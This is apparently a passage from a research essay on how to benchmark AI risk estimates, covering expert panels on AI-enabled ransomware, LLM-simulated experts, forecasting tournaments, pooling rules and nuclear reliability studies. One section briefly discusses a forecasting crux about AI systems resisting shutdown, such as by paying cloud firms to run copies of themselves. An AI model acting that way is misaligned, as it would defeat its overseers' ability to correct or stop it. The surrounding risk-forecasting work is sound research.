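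The table gives every final estimate. The times are how long the fastest human team took to solve each Cybench task. Two of the experts gave estimates only for the first two tasks.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
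| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI system that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated and tidy while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. For the hardest task, Group A's average uplift estimate was 47 percentage points and Group B's was 13.

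Agreement was near-perfect within Group B, which estimated a small uplift, and almost as close within Group A, which estimated a large one. If only one group had taken part, the organisers would have reported strong agreement on its estimate, and the spread would not have shown them that the other group disagreed.

The discussions probably caused some of this. One member of Group B noted that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. But members' individual estimates for the second task differed between the groups before they discussed it, so the mix of people may have mattered as well. With three or four people in each group, the pilot can't separate the two causes.

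The disagreement could also be much larger in a full risk model, because both lines of reasoning apply to most steps of an attack. Group A's average estimate for the hardest task was 1.9 times Group B's. If the same ratio appeared in four steps, the groups' estimates of the chance of a successful attack would differ by a factor of about 13.

In the later ransomware study, SaferAI brought all nine experts together for one discussion. This gave each expert more arguments to consider, but the study could produce only one consensus. Researchers who later reanalysed the answers found that the spread of the experts' estimates shrank by about a quarter between the two rounds. An exercise that kept only the second-round answers would lose that part of the disagreement, so organisers should analyse the first-round answers too.

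### Why this is not yet a multi-team exercise

SaferAI wrote the risk model, the baseline and the questions, chose the benchmark tasks, and decided how to combine the answers. The nine experts took part as independent individuals, not as teams. An independent team would look for its own data, decide whom to consult and choose how to turn opinions into a distribution.

The common baseline hides the most disagreement. Suppose two teams agree that AI will double the number of criminal groups, but one thinks there are 10 groups today and the other thinks there are 40. Their estimates of the total risk would differ by a factor of four. SaferAI's experts couldn't have revealed a disagreement like this, because they all started from SaferAI's figure. The cybersecurity expert who reviewed the baseline had also seen that figure first.

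SaferAI also used the baseline to decide which questions to ask. To save the experts' time, it skipped every step with a baseline probability of at least 85%, since AI could raise such a step's chance of success by no more than 18% in relative terms. That is reasonable if the 85% estimate is right, but a second team that put the same step at 50% would think AI could double its chance of success.

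The choice of tasks may have mattered too. The experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest for BountyBench than for Cybench. SaferAI suggests that BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or that the five tasks it picked from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty. Estimates based on another team's choice of five BountyBench tasks might have shown which explanation is right.

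In a proper shared-model stage, the organisers would send out the model with every value blank. Each team would give a baseline value and a value with AI for every factor, without talking to the other teams, and would submit its raw answers as well as its distributions. The organisers could then process all the raw answers in the same way to see how much of the spread came from the teams' statistical methods.

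### Language models in the experts' place

This would need many experts, and people who know both AI and cybersecurity are scarce. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that LLM-simulated experts could replace or supplement human ones, as long as they follow a similar structured process. If simulated experts could count as teams, an organiser with five human teams could easily have twenty.

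SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and gave it five personas with different backgrounds in security. SaferAI prompted it to break each benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they were, consider how an AI system with those abilities could help an attacker, and then give an estimate and a range. SaferAI collected only one round of answers because a second had made little difference in early tests.

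The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total uplift could be more than ten times as high as the language model's.

A few low values can produce a gap of that size, because the model multiplies its three main quantities (groups, attempts and loss). If two of them are 70% lower, the product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of what it would have been. If all three are 70% lower, it is under 3%. Since 70% was the largest shortfall, a more realistic case might be three factors that are each 54% lower, which leaves about a tenth. The few very high values in the human results would widen the gap, and comparing medians instead of means would probably narrow it.

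The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because the language model and the experts saw the same baseline, and a sensible answer for the easier tasks is often close to it. Two estimators who both raise a 50% baseline to 55% will agree even if neither knows anything about ransomware.

The language model also sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that this system could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' distributions had longer tails for more capable AI, as one would expect for systems that nobody had seen yet, but the language model's distributions showed no such pattern.

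This matters for SaferAI's wider results because human experts estimated the uplift for only one of its nine cyber scenarios. The language model estimated the other eight, and one cybersecurity expert checked its values for implausible ones. SaferAI accepts that the totals may be too low as a result.

### Testing a panel of language models

Scalable Delphi, a method published in February 2026, uses several copies of a language model to play different experts. Each gives estimates with reasons, another copy summarises the answers without recommending a value, and the panel then revises its estimates. Since nobody knows the true number of future ransomware attacks, the developers tested the method on questions whose answers they could check, and then compared it with human panels.

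In the main test, the panel predicted how well an AI system would do on a capability benchmark, given descriptions of that system and other systems' results. Across three security benchmarks, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and they improved as the panel received more information. When the developers asked the models to state Cybench scores without this information, the errors were about three to four times as large, so the models weren't simply remembering the answers.

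These are good results, but the comparisons with human panels suggest that filling a gap in a table of test scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will use a new technology. The developers repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Both models gave estimates close to the human experts' for most probabilities. The table gives the median answers on the two counts, for an AI system that can solve the hardest task.

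| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| The two multiplied | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two language models differ by a factor of 19 on the number of attempts, while GPT-5.1 and the human experts differ by a factor of 1.4. SaferAI had found that its language model gave lower estimates than people did. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were far higher, so organisers can't assume that language models generally guess low and correct for that. Both panels wrote about the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, and their written reasons explain almost nothing about why the numbers were so far apart.

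A comparison with the pilot has a different problem. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points from Group A's, while the two human groups were almost 17 points apart. The model's closeness to Group A doesn't show that its estimates were accurate, because Group B may have been right instead.

The developers also repeated a study in which experts on ice sheets estimated future sea-level rise. For 2050 with strong warming, both language models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' median of 120. As with ransomware, the models did worst where information was scarcest, and their medians for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

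### A misreading that spread through a panel

The question about ransoms in the ransomware study led to an especially informative mistake. SaferAI stated in its worksheet that 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000 each, and then asked for the average ransom. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In both language-model panels, four of the five personas started from the average over all victims, which is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

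The fifth persona in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. When it saw that the others' estimates were much lower, it cut its own to $275,000. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently. Discussion in the Claude panel therefore turned an estimate based on the right reading into a compromise with estimates based on a wrong one, which could easily happen in human teams too.

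The final written reasons from Claude Opus 4.1 didn't mention the $165,000. The developers found it only by reading the longer reasoning the model produced before answering. They then rewrote the question to make clear it was about victims who pay. After that, every persona in both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

$165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, and 70% was also the largest shortfall in SaferAI's own comparison of its language model with people. This may be a coincidence. SaferAI used a different model and different prompts, so the match doesn't show that the same ambiguity was responsible, but that possibility is worth checking before concluding that the language model is more conservative in its estimates about crime.

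Language models can already do a good job of finding ambiguities in a specification. Before sending it to human teams, organisers could put every question to several models and look for answers that cluster around different starting points. Repeating SaferAI's 50 questions cost the developers less than $100 per model. For a few dollars, this check can find an ambiguity that could otherwise take up a whole round of the exercise.

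### How many teams is a crowd of models?

Giving one language model several personas doesn't produce several teams. In the repeat of the ransomware study, the choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of persona did. Different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points at first and 0.5 points after seeing each other's answers. The same persona on different models differed by an average of 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points afterwards.

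In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question used the wording of a 2023 survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
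| Language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Kauk doesn't think the models' answers are independent judgements. Eighteen percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the survey's question and published results may well have been in the training data. The models could mostly be repeating an average of what people have written. An organiser who counted each model as a team would seem to have found a remarkable consensus on one of the most disputed questions in the field.

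Agreement among estimators who share a source can be worth very little. Suppose all the estimates are equally precise, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ such estimates is then only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent estimates and 241 models are worth 1.99. Adding more could never bring the number above 2.

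Nobody knows the real correlation, because calculating it would require knowing the true risk. The narrow spread doesn't reveal it, since an error shared by all the models wouldn't widen the spread. If the models all learned from the same surveys, they could have given the same answers whether the true probability was 0.1% or 60%.

A more favourable explanation is that the models may have weighed the same public arguments and reached a sensible answer, in which case better models might be expected to agree more. The spread did narrow, from a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 among those released on or after that date. Estimates also rose with model price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so the models weren't all repeating one number. But newer models may also share more of their training data, as Kauk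 notes. Giving a model more time to reason also barely changed its estimate, which would be a little surprising if the models were working the answer out, but doesn't rule that out.

The ransomware results fit the less favourable explanation better. The models agree closely on existential risk, for which a large literature gives percentages. But there was no published figure for how many criminal groups would use a particular AI system to attack small firms, and two leading models' estimates differed by a factor of more than six. Two models and one kind of crime are limited evidence, but an organiser could easily test the explanation by asking many models for quantities that nobody has publicly estimated. If their answers varied much more than on familiar questions, the agreement on familiar questions would probably come from the training data.

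Until someone does this, language models shouldn't count as teams in a benchmark exercise, and the organisers should calculate the spread among human teams only. They could still show the language models' answers in a separate column, with one entry for each underlying model however many personas it was given. If several human teams used the same language model to produce their estimates, their results would share its errors too, so each team should disclose which language models it used and for which risk factors.

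## Third stage: the same evidence, then the same values

Teams that share a risk model can still trust different crime figures, read different tests of AI systems and talk to different experts. In the third stage, the organisers give every team the same file of evidence and time to discuss it. Later they also give every team the same values to put into the model, so the teams only have to do the calculation.

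Sharing evidence has some precedent. Forecasting researchers have asked people who disagree about AI risk to read each other's reasons and argue about them, in one project for four months. The participants had no shared risk model, so these projects show the effect of discussion among people who still picture the problem differently.

### What months of discussion changed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

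Experts and superforecasters still disagreed. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth of that. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a chance of roughly 3%, which is only the experts' figure.

Individuals were much further apart than the groups. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, but superforecasters' first-stage answers ranged from exactly zero to 21.9%.

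The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

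The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 250-fold gap that Lohn analysed comes from the starting figures.

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 points | 250 |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 167 |

In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth. On the log scale it shrank by only 7%.

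Even that movement didn't all come from the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers of a benchmark exercise could easily attribute a change to their evidence file when it came from the news.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement that remained. But the institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly. Teams recruited more neutrally would probably start closer together and might hold their views less firmly.

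### Looking for a fact that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, would find that AI systems could operate autonomously in ways that included resisting shutdown. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

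In an invented example of this kind of calculation, a concerned person thinks an AI system has a 50% chance of passing such a test by 2030, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 10%.

| | Concerned person's risk | Sceptic's risk | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24% | 1% | 23 points | 24 |
| If an AI passes | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points | 5.5 |
| If none passes | 18% | 0.5% | 17.5 points | 36 |

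If the organisers use the average of the two people's probabilities, 30%, the expected difference is 19.6 points, 15% smaller than now. If an AI passes, the difference in points grows slightly, while the ratio falls from 24 to 5.5. If none passes, the difference shrinks and the ratio rises. The institute measured the difference in points, so an exercise that measures spread on a log scale could produce a different list of cruxes.

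The real question was also somewhat ambiguous. An AI system might resist shutdown by paying several cloud companies to run copies of itself, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people who read the question differently could both claim the result proved them right.

A 5% reduction is small for one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks. Several questions together would presumably explain more, though their effects would overlap. The participants disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

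Some of this disagreement came from the groups' different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. It's hard to imagine how a team could use an evidence file to choose between these starting points.

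The two groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years, which covered a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. So the disagreement about 2100 may be partly about timing and partly about whether AI would kill everyone or do some lesser harm. The question changed both the period and the definition of harm, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A benchmark exercise could ask about the longer period and the wider definition separately, with almost no extra work.

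### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used a lighter procedure with many more people. The experts rated AI risks in September 2025, saw charts of the ratings along with anonymous comments, and could revise their answers in October and again in November. Of the 272 who took part, 214 finished all three rounds.

The experts' typical estimates of harm were fairly close, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method reveals such disagreements without resolving them. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about risks with a partial record, such as cybercrime. This slightly supports starting with ransomware.

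Their averages give some idea of how much individuals differed. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval is for the mean and would narrow if more people answered. If all 120 experts with relevant knowledge answered, its width implies that their individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, the standard deviation can only be larger than the mean if most answers were below the mean and a minority were very high.

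Two features of the study make it harder to measure the effect of the rounds. The survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers, so anyone who did nothing appeared to have chosen to keep them. And 58 people left before the end, so the spread of answers could have changed because of who dropped out. But the data are public, so anyone could calculate the change between rounds for the 214 people who stayed.

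Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their own method couldn't. The 2023 project isn't encouraging, but it was about extinction by 2100, and questions about the next five years should be easier to settle with evidence.

### Fixing what AI can do

Organisers can remove one large source of disagreement by telling everyone to assume a particular AI capability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this for 13 capabilities. The median expert's estimate of yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that, by early 2026, an AI system had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar results.

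The study's summary gives a 95% interval around each median. With 46 experts, such an interval covers roughly the middle third of the individual answers, so the lowest and highest answers could be a thousandfold apart without changing it.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the test by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second of these capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

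Suppose one expert holds both median views, a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. The expert must then give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the expert learns that AI has passed, the overall estimate should rise fivefold, even though the expert's opinions about terrorists and viruses haven't changed.

A real expert might instead decide that a test that AI can pass so early is a poor guide to how much it can help a terrorist. That is reasonable, but it is a new opinion about the evidence. Organisers would only notice it if they recorded each team's estimate both before and after handing out the test results.

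The same study shows that safeguards change the estimate even when everyone assumes the same AI. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Two teams could therefore differ by about a factor of three if only one assumed these safeguards.

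The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of May and June 2026 fixed the pace of AI progress in a similar way. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Forecasts of cybercrime losses varied much less between scenarios. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, a ratio of 1.5. If teams assume different rates of AI progress without saying so, the mismatch will probably distort comparisons of catastrophe estimates far more than comparisons of ransomware estimates.

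The forecasters broadly agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. A shared scenario does not settle that dispute, because most risk models leave out the effect of smaller disasters on government action.

In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event by 2050 would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction. The panels and dates differ, but superforecasters seem to doubt the most extreme outcomes in particular, rather than harm from AI in general.

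### Combining the same answers

Suppose the organisers now fix the values too. If they supply one number for each risk factor, the teams should all get the same result. But the evidence will often include several experts' answers to one question, and each team needs a rule for combining them.

Say three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean are

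$$\frac{0.1\% + 1\% + 10\%}{3} = 3.7\% \qquad\qquad \sqrt[3]{0.1\% \times 1\% \times 10\%} = 1\%$$

Two teams with identical evidence can thus publish figures that differ by a factor of 3.7. Each rule suits a different view of why the experts disagree. If a team thinks that one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, the chance of a catastrophe is 3.7%. If it thinks that all three are estimating the same underlying number, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, then 1% is the better estimate.

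The rules are also sensitive to different outliers. Adding a fourth expert who says 0.0001% lowers the arithmetic mean only to 2.8%, but the geometric mean to 0.1%. The superforecasters' first answers about extinction by 2030 would distort both means. If all 80 answered, the person who said 21.9% would alone raise the arithmetic mean to at least 0.27%, more than 2,700 times the median. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

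The arithmetic mean also depends on when a team averages. In the earlier example of nine experts with one pessimist, the average of their totals was about 17 times the baseline, but averaging each factor first gives 6.7 times. In a model that multiplies its factors, the geometric mean gives the same result in either order.

Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005), in *Formal Expert Judgement*, an overview from the JRC, describe versions of both rules for whole probability distributions. If expert $i$ has the distribution $f_i$ and the weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, then the combined distribution $f$ is

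$$f = \sum_i w_i f_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log f = \sum_i w_i \log f_i + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

The second rule can go badly wrong when people disagree deeply. In the adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. If each group's 90% interval ran from a third of its median to three times its median, and both distributions were bell curves on the log scale, the second rule would produce another bell curve, centred on 1.5%, with a 90% interval from about 0.5% to 4.6%. The sceptics' interval would end at 0.36% and the concerned group's would start at 6.7%, so the combined distribution would put 90% of its probability in a range that both groups consider very unlikely. Simola and colleagues advise against merging the distributions in cases like this, and suggest keeping them separate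 to test how much the final result depends on each.

**Weighting** the three experts above at 60%, 30% and 10%, instead of equally, lowers the arithmetic mean from 3.7% to about 1.4%. One way to set weights is to ask everyone some extra questions with known answers, then give more weight to people whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the truth. Cooke (2007) says structured expert judgement aims to treat expert opinions like scientific data. Simola and colleagues report that many writers still prefer equal weights, partly because an expert who gets a low weight may stop supporting the result.

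Good test questions for AI catastrophes would be hard to find. The virology forecasts are an obvious candidate, since most of the experts expected that result later than it came. But someone can misjudge when AI will pass a test and still have a good idea of how many people would try to start an epidemic.

A Bayesian team might treat each expert's answer as a noisy observation of the true value, which can greatly change the stated uncertainty even when the answers stay the same. Suppose ten experts all give the same median, with a 90% interval from a tenth of it to ten times it. The first pooling rule leaves that interval unchanged. If a team instead assumes that the ten experts' errors are independent, the interval shrinks to between about half the median and twice the median. If the team assumes the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about a fifth of the median to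 5.5 times it.

### The shape of the tail, and events that happen together

Experts usually give a few points on a distribution, and someone then has to fit a curve to them. Simola and colleagues mention the extreme percentiles, where catastrophes lie, as a particular problem because teams may have to extend the curve beyond the points the experts gave.

Suppose every team receives the same three figures for a year's losses from some kind of AI-assisted attack: a median of $100 million and a 90% interval from $10 million to $1 billion. One team fits a bell curve on the log scale. Another uses the same curve up to $1 billion, then assumes that the chance of exceeding a given loss falls tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Both give a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion.

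| Chance of losing more than | Bell curve on the log scale | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.00004% | 0.05% |

For a loss of over $100 billion, the teams' estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The experts' three figures aren't enough to determine which team is right. If the specification covers catastrophes, the organisers should have the experts estimate the tail directly, or at least require every team to report which curve it used.

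Assuming that events are independent can cause similar errors. It usually makes the estimate too low when an attacker has to complete every step, as in the earlier examples of pumps and barriers, and too high when any one of several events would be enough.

The MIT study is a good test case for the second kind of error. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to add the risks up this way. They didn't ask for the joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

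Organisers could fill that gap with cross-impact analysis, which Simola and colleagues describe. Gordon and Helmer devised it in the 1960s because Delphi studies treated each event separately. The organisers put the events in a grid and ask how each event, if it occurred, would change the probability of every other. This takes 552 questions for 24 risks, which is far too many for a survey, but a manageable 20 for an attack with five steps.

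### Five methods on one nuclear problem

Nuclear analysts have also compared whole procedures for obtaining and combining expert judgements. *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2* (Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues, 2001) describes a European project on the part of a risk assessment that covers severe accidents, meaning what happens after a reactor core is damaged. After a survey of the available methods, the participants applied five structured ones to the same problem and compared the results using measures they had designed for the purpose.

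The first problem, based on a JRC experiment called FARO L-24, was how molten fuel would interact with cooling water. Using an experiment was a clever choice because it has a measured outcome. The second problem was whether hydrogen would burn or explode when operators restored power after a blackout and flooded the damaged core with water.

The methods also differed mathematically. Simola and colleagues report that two of the participants used Bayesian approaches. The Finnish participant treated the points on the experts' curves as a sample from a single unknown distribution, assumed almost nothing about it at the start, and updated its estimate with each expert's answers. As the example of the ten experts shows, such a choice can affect the width of the final range even if all participants interview the same experts.

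Cojazzi and colleagues don't name a best method in their abstract or report how far apart the five results were, so the project is more useful as a design than as evidence about the size of the effect. The organisers also collected judgements without any formal procedure, and *Benchmark Exercise on Expert Judgement Techniques in PSA Level 2* (2001), a separate JRC report, evaluates them. An AI exercise should collect and evaluate informal judgements too. If an informal conversation with the same experts gives roughly the same range as a month of structured elicitation, the organisers could spend the elicitation money on another team.

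The second problem is closer to what AI analysts face, because the experts had to develop scenarios instead of estimating a quantity in a predefined one. But the participants did only preliminary work on it, mostly after the project had ended. To avoid this, the organisers of an AI exercise could compare elicitation methods on one small part of the shared model, such as the number of criminal groups that would adopt a new AI tool. They could also set aside time at the start for a second comparison, on a scenario that nobody has defined yet.

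## Whether agreement between teams would mean they are right

Teams can agree and still be wrong. Measurement researchers distinguish reliability (different people get the same answer) from validity (the answer is correct). The staged design measures reliability, and in the later stages the organisers create part of the agreement.

Suppose criminals can attack small firms directly or through a company that supplies their software. In the own-model stage, three teams consider only direct attacks and estimate the yearly loss at about $40 million. Two teams include both routes and estimate it at about $90 million. The organisers then choose a shared model that includes only direct attacks, and all five teams give estimates between $38 million and $42 million. If the true figure is $90 million, the shared model has led two teams to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one, while the ratio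 of the highest estimate to the lowest has fallen from more than 2 to 1.1.

The organisers could avoid this mistake by putting every team's routes into the shared model, but the model would still omit any route that no team thought of. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that risk models cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios, so that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds.

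Teams can also agree because they took their numbers from the same place. In the later phases of the JRC's exercise on human error, every team used the same two methods, THERP and SLIM. Boring and colleagues report that the two methods' results overlapped strongly, partly because teams had used THERP to calibrate SLIM. Something similar would happen in an AI exercise if several teams started from SaferAI's baseline or consulted the same few people who know both AI and cybercrime.

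### Predictions compared with real crews

The JRC had no record of how operators actually performed, so it couldn't tell which team was closest to the truth. A later study of human reliability analysis (HRA) did have one, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). In that study, 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely control-room crews were to fail at 15 tasks during simulated accidents. One team used two methods, so there were 14 sets of predictions. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway then ran the accidents in a full-scale simulator with 14 crews of licensed operators. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, the main difference from earlier studies was that this one compared predictions with data, while the earlier ones had compared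 methods with each other.

The organisers kept the predictions and results apart. The crews didn't know which accidents were coming. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions finished its review before it saw how the crews had done.

Each crew faced an easy and a hard version of two accidents. In one accident, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the hard version, the radiation readings that would normally help had also failed. Seven of the 14 crews didn't do this in time. One team had estimated a 2% chance of failure. If that were right and the crews failed independently, the chance of seven or more failures would be about 4 in a billion.

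Many of the methods underestimated the hardest tasks, a pattern the NRC calls fairly systematic. In the burst-tube accident, two teams using versions of a method called ASEP assumed that once a crew had started on its emergency procedures, it no longer needed to diagnose anything. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps. Leaving out diagnosis in effect gave one of the main routes to failure a probability of zero. When two teams agree because they share a mistaken assumption like this, their agreement provides no more assurance than one team's estimate.

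A shared rule also led teams to overestimate a risk. In the other accident, the plant loses the water supply to its steam generators, and the crew has to start emergency cooling before the generators boil dry. In the hard version, some water-level indicators gave false readings, and seven of the ten crews whose runs the researchers could analyse missed that deadline. All seven then started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had followed the usual practice of assuming that one failure makes the next more likely, so they overestimated the chance that crews would fail at this later task. By then the crews had more time and fewer competing jobs, and the suspiciously flat readings had shown them that the indicators were faulty.

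A team estimating AI risk could make a similar mistake if it accounts for skilled attackers getting past several safeguards but overlooks that one safeguard's failure can alert the company, which then watches the attacker's account more closely. Teams that use the same correlation between safeguards would all miss this effect.

For a typical task in the burst-tube accident, the predictions differed by about a factor of 100, even after excluding the highest and lowest. In the other accident, the factor was about 10 or slightly more. No method gave consistently high or low predictions. This matters because regulators often assume that a simple method will err on the side of caution, and use it to decide which risks they can safely ignore.

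### What a few crews can't test

The simulator was much better at showing that a prediction was too low than at testing low predictions for easy tasks. When no crew failed in 14 attempts, NRC's 90% range for the true chance of failure ran from 0.01% to 13%. Predictions of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10 would both fall within that range. When seven out of ten crews failed, the top of the range was only about twice the bottom.

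More runs wouldn't solve this for very rare failures. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 per run, 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of producing no failures. If it were 1 in 10,000, that chance would be 90%. So 1,000 runs without a failure would be only modest evidence for the lower figure, and no laboratory could afford to pay for that many runs of each task.

The researchers therefore also recorded delays, confusion and poor coordination, and used these with the failure counts to rank the tasks by difficulty, so that two tasks with no failures could have different ranks. The analysts' probabilities often put the tasks in a different order from this ranking, especially in the burst-tube accident. An AI trial could record how far each participant got and where they became stuck, which would be useful even if nobody completed the whole attack.

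### Why teams using the same method differed

SPAR-H was the only method in the Halden study that two separate teams used. An analyst using SPAR-H starts with a failure rate of 1 in 100 for a task that involves diagnosis, or 1 in 1,000 for a simple action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress and complexity. One team treated most of the tasks as simple actions and could cite the manual in support. Unlike the other team, it was too optimistic about the hardest tasks.

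The two teams also classified misleading indicators differently. One counted them under complexity, which can multiply the failure rate by at most 5, and the other under the design of the controls, which can multiply it by up to 50. An analyst could get 0.5% by choosing the lower option both times, or 50% by choosing the higher. Because the method allows a hundredfold difference, readers learn little from seeing its name on a report.

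*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up designed to separate the effects of the method from those of the analyst. Nine teams, at least two for each of four methods, predicted how four American crews would handle five tasks. This time the teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers. With a few exceptions, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other.

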